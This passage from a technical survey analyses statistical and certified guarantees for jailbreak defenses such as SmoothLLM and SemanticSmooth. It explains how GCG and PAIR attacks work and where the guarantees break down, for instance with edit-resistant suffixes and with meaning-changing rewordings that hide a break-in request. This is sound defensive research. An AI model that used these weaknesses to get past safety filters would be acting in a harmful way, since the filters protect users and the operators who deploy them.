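The same problem arises when somebody tries several paraphrasing instructions and reports the one with the best vote. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) accounts for this kind of choice when selecting one of N candidate prompts for a safety filter, by making the Clopper–Pearson bounds strict enough that all N hold simultaneously. The simplest way to do this is to divide the permitted error by N. Choosing the instruction on one sample and certifying it on a fresh one also works.

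### Average-case and worst-case robustness

Even when the sampling is done perfectly, f can still mislabel many rewordings. Suppose the vote share is 0.999 and the generator has a billion equally likely rewordings of x. Then f gives the wrong label to a million of them. Picking rewordings at random would take about 1,000 tries on average to find one, but attacks such as PAIR revise the text after each unsuccessful try and can find one much sooner.

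A larger sample still can't rule out failures. Even if 1,000 sampled rewordings all get the same label, the most we can conclude at 99.9% confidence is that no more than 6.9 million of a billion possible rewordings get a different one. Showing that there are none would require checking every rewording or proving a theorem about f.

This makes the single-input guarantee an average-case statement. It limits the share of failures under one distribution, whereas a worst-case statement rules out any failure in a perturbation set. The million texts are also failures of f, the undefended model. If an attacker sends one of them to the smoothed defense, the generator rewords it again, and the defense takes a vote over new copies that nobody has sampled. A neighborhood guarantee depends on whether we can infer anything about that new vote from the vote on x.

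Average-case robustness can still be worth having for its own sake. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, made it a formal goal for image classifiers. (Robey later co-wrote the SemanticSmooth article.) They choose a distribution over the allowed changes δ and a tolerance ρ, and call for

P(h(x + δ) ≠ y) ≤ ρ,

where h is the classifier and y is the correct label. With ρ = 0.01, the classifier may fail on 1% of the changes. As ρ approaches zero, the goal approaches worst-case robustness.

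Robey and colleagues argue that a few rare changes account for most of the drawbacks of worst-case robustness. Training against the worst change usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and for some problems it can require arbitrarily more data. They proved that, in certain high-dimensional settings, requiring robustness to most changes doesn't reduce accuracy. *PROVEN* (2018), an earlier method, also used this weaker goal. Under assumed random noise and an accepted risk of 0.01%, its certified bounds were up to 78.9% larger than the worst-case ones for small networks, and up to 32.8% larger for large networks.

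A vote over rewordings can test for this kind of robustness directly, provided that A is the correct label. If A gets 940 of 1,000 votes, the share of failures is at most 0.087 at 99.9% confidence, which meets a tolerance of 0.1 but not one of 0.05. At the same confidence, a tolerance of 0.01 requires at least 688 votes with no failures, and a tolerance of 0.001 requires 6,905. Small samples are weak evidence even when they contain no failures. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), one policy for deciding when a model should answer made no errors of a certain kind in 41 cases, but the upper bound on its error rate was still 7%.

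Suppose 200,000 customers ask a company's chatbot whether they can return an opened product, each in their own words and without trying to get a wrong answer. If the failure share is 0.1%, about 200 of them will get one, and the company can decide whether that is acceptable. A worst-case guarantee would be stronger than the company needs, and achieving it might make the chatbot's answers worse for everybody.

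Wording matters in ordinary use. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tested whether four models would keep an answer when challenged, wording each challenge in three ways. The outcomes agreed only moderately across phrasings.

However, the bound applies to customers only if they word their questions much as the generator does. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* used Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to reword each of its 285 questions once, and found no reliable change in the choices of four models. The paper states that this conclusion covers only the rewrites tested, not arbitrary rewording. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) offers a deliberately cautious estimate of risk for cases where the distribution of changes is unknown.

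### Certificates for a distribution of prompts

Several research groups now certify language models with bounds of this kind and claim nothing more. For example, the article on counterfactual bias by Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues starts with a set of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention, such as a man or a woman in the same profession. A program puts the same random text in front of every prompt in the set, the model replies to each, and a bias detector compares the replies. After 50 independent repetitions, the Clopper–Pearson method gives a 95% confidence interval for the probability of an unbiased result.

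The random text comes from one of three distributions: meaningless strings, mixtures of known jailbreaks, or a known jailbreak with noise added to the model's numerical representation of it. The certificates revealed problems that a simpler test missed. When the prompts began with one standard jailbreak, GPT-4's replies about professions were unbiased 99.9% of the time. With random mixtures of jailbreaks, the average interval for the probability of an unbiased reply was 0.80 to 0.96 for GPT-4 and 0.22 to 0.42 for Mistral-7B, a small open model.

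Many of the other intervals run from 0.93 to 1.0, which is about the best that 50 repetitions can give, even when every result is unbiased. These intervals therefore don't distinguish a model that is biased 5% of the time from one that is never biased.

Chaudhary and colleagues call their results average-case because nothing shows that the random texts are the worst possible ones. Their method accepts any program that produces independent draws, so it could use a paraphrase generator. The certificate would then be a guarantee for only the one prompt that the generator reworded.

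The first version of the work, *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), explains the choice of this kind of certificate. It calls checking that a model is fair on all inputs futile, since attacks will always find some exceptions. It also rejects randomized smoothing, because the guarantees apply to the smoothed model instead of the original and every reply requires far more computation.

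In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) introduce a programming language for describing distributions of prompts, and argue that statistical certificates are the strongest guarantees attainable for real-world systems. This may well be true of a large model used as it is, but it isn't true of every system built around one. A defense that votes over masked copies of the input can have a worst-case proof, like the one for five changed words in a 20-word text.

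The distribution can be adversarial. *Lumos* reports, with 95% confidence, that a small Qwen model has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under a distribution of adversarial prompts. Such prompts make the test more demanding, but the result is still a failure rate over that distribution, and a new attack may use prompts that the distribution almost never produces.

### Rewordings that change the meaning

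A bound on the vote share covers the texts that the generator produces. People often want to know about all texts with the same meaning as x. The generator produces only some of these, and it also produces some texts with a different meaning.

Some of SemanticSmooth's example rewordings change the meaning of the prompt. One prompt asks for a film review in English, all in lower case, and its summary leaves out the English requirement. Changing the tense turns "Write a detailed review" into "Wrote a detailed review", which is no longer a request. In a jailbreak about mail fraud, the version laid out as a document is about email fraud instead.

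A high vote share can be misleading when the rewordings change the prompt's meaning. Suppose a prompt asks three questions about the history of door locks and then asks how to get into a neighbor's house unnoticed. A model writes 1,000 summaries of the prompt, and 940 of them mention only the history. The chatbot answers those 940 and refuses the 60 that include the break-in. We can then say with 99.9% confidence that the chatbot would answer at least 91% of the summaries the model generates from this prompt. That bound is correct, even though the chatbot refused every summary that contained the harmful request.

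SemanticSmooth would return one of the harmless history answers, but DR-Smoothing would pass the original prompt to the chatbot, break-in included.

People can estimate how often rewording changes the meaning by comparing a random sample of rewordings with the original. Suppose they check 100 and find no change of meaning. Then, at 99.9% confidence, at most 6.7% of all rewordings change the meaning. Subtracting this from 91.3%, the lower bound on the share of rewordings that get label A, leaves at least 84.6% that both keep the meaning and get label A. Each of the two bounds can fail 0.1% of the time, so the combined confidence is 99.8%.

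Another option is to filter out bad rewordings before the vote. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) does this when testing guard models, which score a chatbot's replies for safety. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* had two judges check its 285 rewritten questions and dropped the 23 that either judge rejected, without considering the tested models' answers. A filter used before a vote should likewise depend only on the texts, because selecting rewordings by their labels could produce any vote share. The bound then applies to the rewordings that pass the filter, though the filter can still make mistakes about meaning.

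### Paraphrases that the generator misses

The generator may also be unable to produce some texts that have the same meaning. One cause is the cutoff in SemanticSmooth, which excludes a word when the probabilities of more likely words already add up to at least one half. Suppose a sentence has ten places where two words fit equally well, and at each place the model gives one word a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4. The first word's probability already exceeds one half, so the cutoff always excludes the second, and the generator can write only one of the 1,024 possible sentences.

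If 1,000 draws from this generator all get a refusal, the bound is 0.993. But all 1,000 draws are the same sentence, and the chatbot might answer the other 1,023 sentences. That wouldn't change the bound, because those sentences have probability zero under q(·|x).

Looser sampling makes word choice more varied, but a generator can still miss whole kinds of rewording. A model that always writes standard English may never produce slang, a regional dialect, or a request spread over several short questions. *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) cites studies in which different types of paraphrase, such as changes of vocabulary or sentence structure, led to different behavior even when the meaning stayed the same. A high vote share on one type of paraphrase is therefore weak evidence about another.

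Checking the generator's samples can reveal changed meanings, but not the rewordings it can't produce, because those never appear in a sample. Finding them requires taking rewordings from another source, such as real users' prompts or a collection of known jailbreaks, and checking whether the generator could have produced each one. *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) applies a similar test to image generators.

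## When the vote on one input carries over to another

We can infer the vote on an unsampled text x′ from the vote on x if the generator produces each rewording with about the same probability from both texts. The classifier f takes only the rewording as input, so it gives a rewording the same label whichever text it came from.

The total variation distance, TV, between the two distributions of rewordings is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no rewording in common.

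### The TV condition

Let p_A and p_B be the vote shares of the winner A and the runner-up B at x, and let TV be the distance between q(·|x) and q(·|x′). The smoothed classifier g then returns A on x′ too, provided that

TV < (p_A − p_B)/2.

A label's vote share is the probability that the copy gets that label, and the probability of any event differs by at most TV between the two distributions. A's share at x′ is therefore at least p_A − TV, and every other label's share is at most p_B + TV. Label A stays ahead if p_A − TV is greater than p_B + TV, which is the condition above. With only two labels, p_B is 1 − p_A, and the condition becomes TV < p_A − 1/2.

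*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) gives this proof for noise added to an image. The proof doesn't depend on how the two distributions arise, so it also holds for a paraphrase generator. It also allows f to be random, as a chatbot usually is. But f must not receive the original prompt along with the rewording, because the label for the same rewording could then depend on whether the original was x or x′.

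If 940 of 1,000 sampled rewordings of x get label A, then A's true vote share at x is at least 0.91, with 99.9% confidence. A therefore also wins the vote at any text x′ for which the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of rewordings of x and x′ is below 0.41. The 99.9% confidence applies to all such texts at once, because the only random sample is the one taken at x.

The masking certificate is a special case. A masked copy that shows a changed word can come from only one of the two texts, so the total variation distance equals Δ, the probability that at least one changed word is visible. In the 20-word example, Δ was 0.447 for five changed words, just under the limit of 0.45 for a vote share of 0.95.

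The guarantee applies to g and doesn't extend to a vote over a few fresh copies. If label A has a vote share of 0.91 at x and the TV is 0.30, its share at x′ could be as low as 0.61. Ten fresh copies would then give A a majority only about 66% of the time.

### Why the condition can't be weaker

Suppose x has ten equally likely rewordings, and f gives label A to nine of them and B to the other. Another text, x′, also has ten equally likely rewordings and shares seven of them with x, so the total variation (TV) distance between the two distributions is 0.3. In the worst case for A, f gives label A to all three rewordings that x′ lacks and B to their three replacements, which leaves A with six votes out of ten.

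If x′ shares only six rewordings, the TV is 0.4 and A could drop to five votes, a tie. If it shares five, A could drop to four and lose. The condition requires a TV below 0.4, the value at which a tie becomes possible. f could also label all the replacements A, but the vote share at x and the TV would be the same, so anyone who knows only those two numbers has to allow for the worse case.

Knowing more about the distributions can give a stronger certificate. For Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 and a vote share of 0.95, the TV condition gives a radius of 0.60, but the theorem of Cohen and colleagues gives 0.82. Their proof uses the relative probability of every noisy copy under x and x′, which TV reduces to one number. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) uses the probability of each altered copy to derive certificates of the stronger kind for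 other forms of randomization.

Even if we know the noise exactly, a guarantee for every possible classifier requires some overlap between the noise distributions at the two inputs. Blum and colleagues also proved that if every classifier whose lead, p_A − p_B, exceeds some value keeps the same winner at both inputs, then the TV is at most that value. In the Gaussian example, the lead is 0.9, and the TV at the edge of the certified radius is 0.59.

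### Gaussian noise and paraphrasers

With Gaussian noise, the copies of x and x′ form identical clouds a distance ‖δ‖ apart, and the TV is

2Φ(‖δ‖/(2σ)) − 1,

which depends only on the length of the change and the noise level. At σ = 0.5, every change of length 0.5 gives a TV of 0.38. A single calculation therefore covers all the images at that distance, and shorter changes give a smaller TV.

An edit to a paraphraser's input can affect every word of its output, so the number of edited words is a poor predictor of the TV. Correcting a typo may leave the distribution almost unchanged, while inserting "not" may change nearly every paraphrase. Vicuna turned GCG suffixes into instructions that it would rarely have written from the request alone, so the TV between its paraphrase distributions with and without the suffix was probably close to 1.

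A language model assigns a definite probability to each rewording of a given text, but we have no formula for how those probabilities change when the text changes. Unless we restrict the model's token probabilities, a one-word edit could produce a total variation distance (TV) near 1 between the two distributions of rewordings.

The arguments used for Gaussian noise are hard to extend even to distributions much simpler than a paraphrase generator's. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), which deals with attacks on training data, notes that Neyman–Pearson certificates are practical only for simple noise. For complicated mixtures, the ratio of the two probabilities is too hard to work with, and each new combination of noise and perturbation set needs its own derivation.

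### A toy paraphraser

Suppose a paraphraser leaves a text unchanged except at n places, where it independently chooses between two words, such as "buy" and "purchase". At each place, it picks the first word with probability 0.6 when it rewords x and 0.4 when it rewords x′, perhaps because the attacker has made the prompt more formal.

The two distributions differ most in the probability that more than half of the choices are first words. That difference is their total variation (TV) distance.

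| Choices (n) | Mostly first words, from x | Mostly first words, from x′ | TV | Vote share must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.317 | 0.37 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.544 | 0.179 | 0.37 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 0.710 | 0.290 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.633 | 0.166 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 40 | 0.870 | 0.074 | 0.80 | impossible |

A vote share of 0.91 is enough for six choices but not for seven. With forty choices, even a unanimous vote fails the condition. Each choice shifts only slightly between the two texts, but someone who sees all forty can usually tell which text the rewording came from. Paraphrasing a paragraph can easily involve more than forty choices.

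In this toy case we know all the probabilities, so we could use the Neyman–Pearson argument instead. A vote share of 0.91 would then cover ten choices, and covering forty would take a share above 0.99. For a real paraphraser, we don't know these probabilities for every x′.

Small differences also add up in images. Blum and colleagues consider an attacker who can change every pixel by a small amount. The variance of the noise has to grow in proportion to the number of pixels to keep enough overlap, so in a large enough image the noise overwhelms the picture.

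SemanticSmooth's cutoff, which excludes less likely words, can reduce the overlap further. With the cutoff, the toy paraphraser always picks the first word for x and the second word for x′. The two texts then share no rewordings, and the TV is 1 after a single choice.

### Measuring the overlap for one pair

If we have both x and x′, we can estimate the TV between their rewordings. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens gives the probability of the whole rewording. We draw rewordings z from q(·|x), calculate the probability of each under both texts, and average

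max(0, 1 − q(z|x′)/q(z|x)).

A rewording that is four times as likely under x as under x′ contributes 0.75, and one that is more likely under x′ contributes 0. This average estimates the TV because the TV is the sum of q(z|x) − q(z|x′) over all texts z that are more likely under x. Dividing each difference by q(z|x) turns the sum into an average over random rewordings of x. In the toy case with one choice, the first word contributes 1 − 0.4/0.6, or one third, and comes up 60% of the time, which gives the correct TV of 0.20.

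Every contribution lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the error. With 1,000 draws, the true TV exceeds the estimate by more than 0.06 at most 0.1% of the time. An estimate of 0.30 would put the TV below 0.36 at 99.9% confidence, which is under the 0.41 that a vote share of 0.91 allows. Together, the two bounds give 99.8% confidence that the vote carries over. The probabilities must reflect any cutoff or other sampling setting that the defense uses, and some companies don't reveal the probabilities at all.

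But anyone who has x′ can reword it 1,000 times and count the votes directly, without assuming the worst about f. This also works for a short list of texts, such as fifty approved phrasings of a question, if we divide the permitted error among the fifty votes.

A neighborhood guarantee is hard to prove because it must hold for every x′. Replacing five words of a 20-word text, with 10,000 words to choose from, gives more than 10²⁴ texts, and checking a sample of them supports only an average-case statement. The pairwise estimate is more useful for ruling out a proof, because a single x′ with a TV above one half shows that the TV condition can't cover the perturbation set.

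### Votes can agree without any overlap

As with Gaussian noise, the vote may stay the same even without a certificate. Suppose one customer asks a question in English, another asks it in French, and the paraphraser rewords each question in its original language. The two sets of rewordings don't overlap, so the TV is 1. The chatbot may still answer nearly all the rewordings in both sets.

The vote depends only on the labels, so two texts can have completely different rewordings and still get label A equally often. In the toy paraphraser with forty choices, a topic classifier that treats "buy" and "purchase" alike would give the same vote for x and x′ despite a TV of 0.80. The vote share for A drops by the full TV only if f assigns A to every rewording that is more likely from x than from x′, and to none that is more likely from x′.

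Ettedgui and colleagues show how more information about f could reduce this gap. They propose testing f with several noise distributions when calculating the certificate, without changing the smoothed classifier. Each extra test rules out some of the worst-case classifiers, and they prove that enough tests bring the certified vote as close to the true worst case as desired. However, their proof needs a number of noise distributions that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, unless we already know something about the boundary between labels.

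### Noise that depends on the input

Even Gaussian noise loses its simple guarantee if the amount of noise varies from image to image. Varying it is useful because an image that f recognizes easily can be classified correctly under heavy noise, which allows a larger certified radius, while a borderline image needs less noise to get the right label.

Several groups therefore searched for the noise level σ that gave each test image the largest radius, and put that σ into the formula of Cohen and colleagues. But the formula is valid only if every neighbor of the image gets the same σ. If the search would choose a different σ for a neighbor, the vote there uses a different distribution. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) showed that the certificates were therefore not justified, since the votes at the test images were real but did not prove the guarantees for their neighbors.

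Súkeník and colleagues also calculated how much σ can vary between inputs. If the vote share at x is 0.999, no certificate based on that vote can cover a neighbor whose σ is below 95.3% of the σ at x on CIFAR-10, or below 99.4% on ImageNet. These limits apply however close the neighbor is, and a neighbor farther away needs a σ even closer to the one at x.

The limits are this strict because images contain so many numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, each with its own noise, which is enough to estimate σ to within about 1.3%. Two noise distributions whose σ differs by 5% therefore barely overlap, and their TV is about 0.94 even when they have the same center.

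A valid certificate is still possible if σ changes slowly enough. Súkeník and colleagues require that

|log σ(x) − log σ(x′)| ≤ r‖x − x′‖

for a small constant r, and then assume the worst noise levels that this allows. In their main experiments r was 0.01 or 0.02, so a change of length 1 could alter σ by only about 1% or 2%. The method did better than constant noise at low noise levels but generally worse at σ = 0.5, and it didn't significantly improve accuracy on unaltered images.

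Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, avoid this restriction by keeping σ constant around each input. One model picks σ from a short list, and a second model classifies the image using that amount of noise. The model that picks σ is also a smoothed classifier, with its own fixed noise level, so its choice stays the same within a certified radius.

Inside that radius every neighbor gets the same noise, and the ordinary Gaussian theorem applies. The final certificate uses the smaller of the two radii, so if the choice of σ is guaranteed within radius 0.9 and the label within 0.7, the certified radius is 0.7. The two error probabilities add together. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues report certified accuracies 15.6% to 20.0% higher, in relative terms, than earlier input-dependent methods at radii from 0.5 to 1.0. Classifying an image takes about 60% more computation than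 with standard smoothing.

Sun and colleagues attribute their greater freedom to a different style of proof from Súkeník's. The constant noise seems more important, because it makes the standard theorem valid within the certified radius. The noise level can differ greatly between two regions, but the certified radius shrinks to zero at the border between them.

This idea would solve only part of the problem for a paraphrase defense. One could try to certify that SemanticSmooth's policy chooses the same alteration for every neighbor, but the paraphraser would still receive x′ instead of x, so its rewordings could change even if its instructions didn't.

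### Synonym tables and random deletion

Some text defenses have distributions whose overlap we can calculate for every x′. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces each word with one drawn uniformly at random from a fixed list of similar words. The perturbation set contains all texts an attacker can make by swapping words for synonyms from a known table.

Suppose the attacker replaces "good" with "great", and their replacement lists have 100 words each, with 98 in common. The overlap at that position is 0.98. The random replacements are independent, so the overlaps multiply across the text, and the TV is 1 minus their product. If each swap leaves an overlap of 0.98, then 29 swaps give a TV of 0.443 and 30 give 0.455. With two labels, a vote share of 0.95 therefore certifies up to 29 swaps.

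Ye and colleagues cover every x′ at once by taking the synonym with the smallest overlap at each position. Multiplying these overlaps gives a lower bound on the overlap for any combination of swaps, so there is no need to check each combination. They also proved that no better bound is possible from the vote shares alone.

In the SAFER experiments, the attacker could replace every word that had a synonym. A published attack of this kind cut the accuracy of an undefended BERT classifier on IMDB film reviews from 91% to 20.1%. With SAFER, the certified accuracy was 87.35%. Certifying a whole review is possible because many swaps don't reduce the overlap. If a word and all the words connected to it through chains of synonyms number fewer than 100, they share one list, so their overlap is complete.

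The probabilities don't have to be equal. *Text-CRS* (2023) calls equal probabilities unrealistic because some synonyms are closer to the original word than others. It uses fixed probabilities based on similarity, which still allow certification. A paraphraser is also more likely to choose some words than others, but its probabilities depend on the rest of the text. SAFER uses the same synonym list for "bank" whether the text is about rivers or money. This produces poor paraphrases, but it is also why the overlaps can be multiplied. The guarantee covers only swaps from the table, not inserted words or a new sentence order.

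Random deletion covers a wider range of edits. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) varies the probability of deleting a word with the text, mainly because long texts can lose a larger share of their words and still get the right label. The noise therefore depends on the input, but its probabilities have a simple formula.

For instance, if a text has 20 different words and the deletion rate is 0.9, the probability of keeping two particular words and deleting the rest is 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1², or 0.00150. If the attacker inserts a new word, the rate for 21 words is 0.905, and the probability of the same two-word copy becomes 0.905¹⁹ × 0.095², or 0.00135. The ratio between such probabilities is known for every copy that both texts can produce, and one can calculate a lower bound on the vote at x′ from these ratios.

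If the deletion rate depends only on the text's length, this bound depends on the vote share at x, the lengths of the two texts, and the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. For five edits, there are at most 21 combinations of insertions, deletions and substitutions to check, however large the vocabulary. Huang and colleagues report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate is up to 30 orders of magnitude higher than with earlier methods.

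If the rate can depend on the text in any way, their bounds still hold, but someone has to check every x′ separately, which they note is only a constant factor better than querying the smoothed classifier on each x′ directly. The problem is even worse for a paraphraser, because it has no single rate to put into a formula.

### One standard form for many texts

Another approach makes the overlap complete. A fixed program first converts each text x into a standard form, c(x), and the paraphraser receives only that form. If x and x′ have the same standard form, their rewordings have identical distributions, so the TV is 0 and g returns the same label for both texts.

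Suppose the program puts everything in lower case, removes extra spaces, and replaces each word with the first word of its synonym group. "Purchase a SOFA" and "buy a couch" then both become "buy a couch". If every word in a ten-word prompt belongs to a group of four, over a million texts (4¹⁰) share the prompt's standard form, even before counting changes of case and spacing, and the guarantee covers all of them.

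This guarantee needs no sampling and holds even when the vote is close, as long as the system breaks ties by a fixed rule. It would also hold without the paraphraser if f were deterministic, because f would then always give the same standard form the same label. The proof depends only on the conversion, though the vote may help stop other attacks.

The program needs a rule for which texts count as equivalent, and similar meanings can form long chains. "Hot" is close to "warm", "warm" to "mild", and "mild" to "cool". If each of these pairs must share a standard form, then "hot" and "cool" must share one too, and f can no longer distinguish them. SAFER's results suggest how much this can reduce accuracy. With a simpler classifier on IMDB, increasing the maximum length of the word lists from 100 to 1,000 reduced the gap between ordinary and certified accuracy from 6.9 points to 2.4. But ordinary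 accuracy fell from 88.1% to 67.5%, because the random replacements could be much less similar to the original words.

The guarantee does not extend outside the groups. If x′ contains even one misspelling that the program doesn't recognize, it gets a different standard form, and the overlap between the rewordings of x and those of x′ is again unknown.

A language model could produce standard forms for a much wider range of texts by rewriting every prompt as a plain request. But it might write different requests for two prompts with the same meaning, even with its randomness turned off. A guarantee would require a proof that it writes the same request for every x′ in the perturbation set.

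## What the guarantees published for jailbreak defenses assume

Masking and synonym tables have neighborhood guarantees because we can calculate how much the altered copies of two texts overlap. The guarantees published for SmoothLLM and DR-Smoothing instead apply to a single fixed attack prompt. They give the defense success probability (DSP), which is the probability that the defense refuses that prompt when the only randomness is in the defense's altered copies. If the DSP is 0.99 and somebody sends the same prompt 100 times, the defense will refuse about 99 times.

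To calculate the DSP, we need to know how often the chatbot refuses a single altered copy of the prompt. The published guarantees either assume something about the attack that determines this rate, or leave the rate unspecified.

### SmoothLLM's proposition

The earliest of these results is in *SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023). Its defense makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes q percent of the characters in each, and answers only if more than half of the copies get an answer.

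Robey and colleagues' proposition covers attacks like GCG, in which a suffix follows a harmful request. They call the suffix k-unstable if the jailbreak fails exactly when at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. If k is 8, the attack still works with up to seven characters changed and fails with eight or more, no matter which characters they are.

Let α be the probability that the chatbot refuses one altered copy. The copies are independent, so the number of refusals follows a binomial distribution, and

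DSP = Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N−t),

where t runs from N/2, rounded up, to N. This formula is correct for any α.

The assumption about k supplies α. If the jailbreak fails exactly when k suffix characters change, then α is the probability that the random edits change at least k suffix characters. The chatbot's behavior no longer appears in the calculation, which only requires counting characters. For a prompt of m characters with m_S in the suffix, and a defense that redraws M characters per copy,

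α = Σ [C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M)] · β_i,

where i runs from k to M or m_S, whichever is smaller. The fraction is the probability that exactly i of the redrawn characters fall in the suffix. The factor β_i is the probability that at least k of those i characters actually change, since a random replacement sometimes matches the original.

The proposition therefore calculates how often random edits reach k, the point at which the attack is assumed to fail. It provides no independent support for that assumption.

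The proof also assumes that edits to the harmful request have no effect. The definition of k-unstable keeps the request intact and changes only the suffix, but SmoothLLM edits the whole prompt. Edits to the request may often help the defense, but a misspelled request could also be harder for the chatbot to recognize as harmful.

The published formula has C(M, i) where it should have C(m_S, i). The version above corrects this error, which would make α almost zero in the example below.

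### How much depends on k

Robey and colleagues report that GCG prompts on Llama-2 average 168 characters, about 96 of them in the suffix. If the defense edits 10% of the prompt, it redraws 16 characters per copy, about nine of them in the suffix on average. The table applies the corrected formula to a prompt with these lengths, using ten copies and an alphabet of 100 characters.

| Changes needed to stop the attack (k) | Refusal probability for one copy (α) | DSP with ten copies |
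|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | above 0.999 |
| 8 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 17 | 0 | 0 |

Every row uses the same lengths and the same defense. If the suffix can withstand four more character changes, the guarantee drops from 99% to almost zero. No copy can have 17 changed characters, so an attack with k = 17 always succeeds under this model.

Nobody can determine k by inspecting a prompt. Proving that a suffix is k-unstable would require checking the chatbot's reply to every possible altered suffix. One could test a random sample of altered copies instead, but the share of refusals in that sample estimates α directly, so k isn't needed.

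The formula is more useful for choosing settings, and Robey and colleagues present it in a section on how to pick N and q. They describe the assumption as simplifying and support it with an experiment. Without a defense, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama-2, and changing 10% of the suffix's characters brought these rates below 1% for some kinds of edit. This is good evidence that most GCG suffixes are fragile, but it doesn't establish k for any particular suffix.

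The assumption fits other attacks much less well. PAIR writes a fluent prompt without a separate suffix, and its success rate on Vicuna only fell from 82% to 47% with SmoothLLM. On GPT-4, it fell from 50% to 25%.

Pratap and colleagues also ran SmoothLLM on the 100 fluent jailbreaks they used against SemanticSmooth, and again predicted that it would fail because its edits leave the meaning intact. Average attack success was 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 13.3% without a defense. On Phi-4, it rose from 24% to 38% (p about 0.03). This increase is less likely to be due to chance than the smaller one with SemanticSmooth, although it is the largest of 30 comparisons.

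Robey and colleagues suggested paraphrasing as an alternative to character edits, but their proposition does not cover it. The definition of k-unstable compares two suffixes of equal length, position by position, and a paraphrase may have a different length and no identifiable suffix. Even with another measure of change, we would need to know how often the paraphraser changes a prompt by at least k, and there is no formula for that.

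### Allowing some attacks to survive

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether GCG and PAIR attacks really stop working at some number of changed characters. They used 500 harmful requests and two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2 and Vicuna. Attack success fell quickly with the first few changes and then leveled off, without any sudden drop to zero. The curve

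success rate after i changes = a · e^(−bi) + c

fitted the results well in every combination of model, attack and type of edit. They explain the shape by supposing that a jailbreak depends on a few critical characters. If each random change has the same chance of hitting one, the probability of missing them all shrinks exponentially. The constant c is the share of attacks that survive however many characters change. PAIR generally had a slower decline and a higher c than GCG.

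They therefore replace k-unstable with a weaker condition. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if, among altered copies with at least k changed suffix characters, at most a share ε still produce a jailbreak. The refusal probability for one copy is then at least

α ≥ (1 − ε) · P(at least k edits fall in the suffix),

and the binomial formula turns this into a lower bound on the DSP. Strictly, the probability should count characters that actually change. With a 100-character alphabet, the difference is small.

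The original assumption is that every copy with fewer than k changes is a successful jailbreak and that no other copy is. Kumarappan and Mehrotra describe this as overly conservative, which is true of the first part, but the second part is optimistic. Introducing ε corrects the second part and lowers the guarantee. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also propose a higher bound that uses the fitted curve to estimate how many copies with fewer than k changes get a refusal.

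### The case study with k = 6

Kumarappan and Mehrotra show how an organization might use the bound. It runs Llama-2 and wants a DSP of at least 95% against GCG-style attacks. It accepts that 5% of sufficiently altered copies may still produce a jailbreak, so ε is 0.05. For random character swaps, the fitted curve is

0.292 · e^(−0.376i) + 0.013,

which first falls below 5% at six changes. The organization therefore sets k to 6.

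In their example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defense edits 24. At least six edits fall in the suffix about 97.8% of the time. Multiplying by 0.95 gives an α of at least 0.93. Kumarappan and Mehrotra conclude that ten copies are typically enough. With ten copies, the bound on the DSP is above 0.9999. Two copies would give 0.995, because a tie counts as a refusal.

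The result depends heavily on the type of edit. When the defense changes a block of adjacent characters instead of scattered ones, the fitted curve levels off at 4.3%. The defense would have to change 28 characters to bring the curve below 5%, but it changes only 24, so no certificate with ε = 0.05 is possible.

They show how to get a certificate for such blocks by using the higher bound. But in a prompt with these lengths, 54% of the possible blocks miss the suffix. For those blocks, the higher bound uses the fitted curve's value at zero changes, which implies a refusal 79% of the time when the suffix is intact. That rate is hard to justify for a suffix that jailbreaks the model, unless the edits to the request stop the attack.

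### An average from known attacks

The case study takes ε from an average over many attack prompts, although the definition applies to each suffix separately. This matters because voting affects different prompts differently.

Suppose there are 100 attack suffixes. Five still work after any number of changes, and the other 95 always fail after six. The average success rate after six changes is 5%, so one would set ε to 0.05, and the formula would give a success rate of about two in 100,000. But those five suffixes would get past the vote every time. The true success rate across the 100 suffixes would be at least 5%, and an attacker who found one of the five could keep using it.

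Part of the average may also come from prompts that never worked. The fitted curve for swaps gives a success rate of about 31% with no changed characters and 4.4% with six. If the curve is accurate at zero, more than two thirds of the prompts failed before any edits. Of the prompts that did work, about 14% may have still worked after six changes, well above the 5% in the case study.

The bound also depends on which attacks went into the average. A new attack might still succeed in 60% of copies with at least six changes, in which case ε should be 0.60 and the bound on the DSP falls from above 0.9999 to 0.34. An operator who has only tested GCG cannot know this in advance. Attackers also have a reason to look for prompts that withstand edits.

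Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge several of these limits. They assume an attacker who doesn't adapt the suffix during a run of the defense, and say the curve must be refitted for each model and type of attack. They list rewordings as future work. In their case study, they also treat the fitted value of ε as exact, so the final bound has no confidence level, unlike a Clopper–Pearson bound from a sample of votes.

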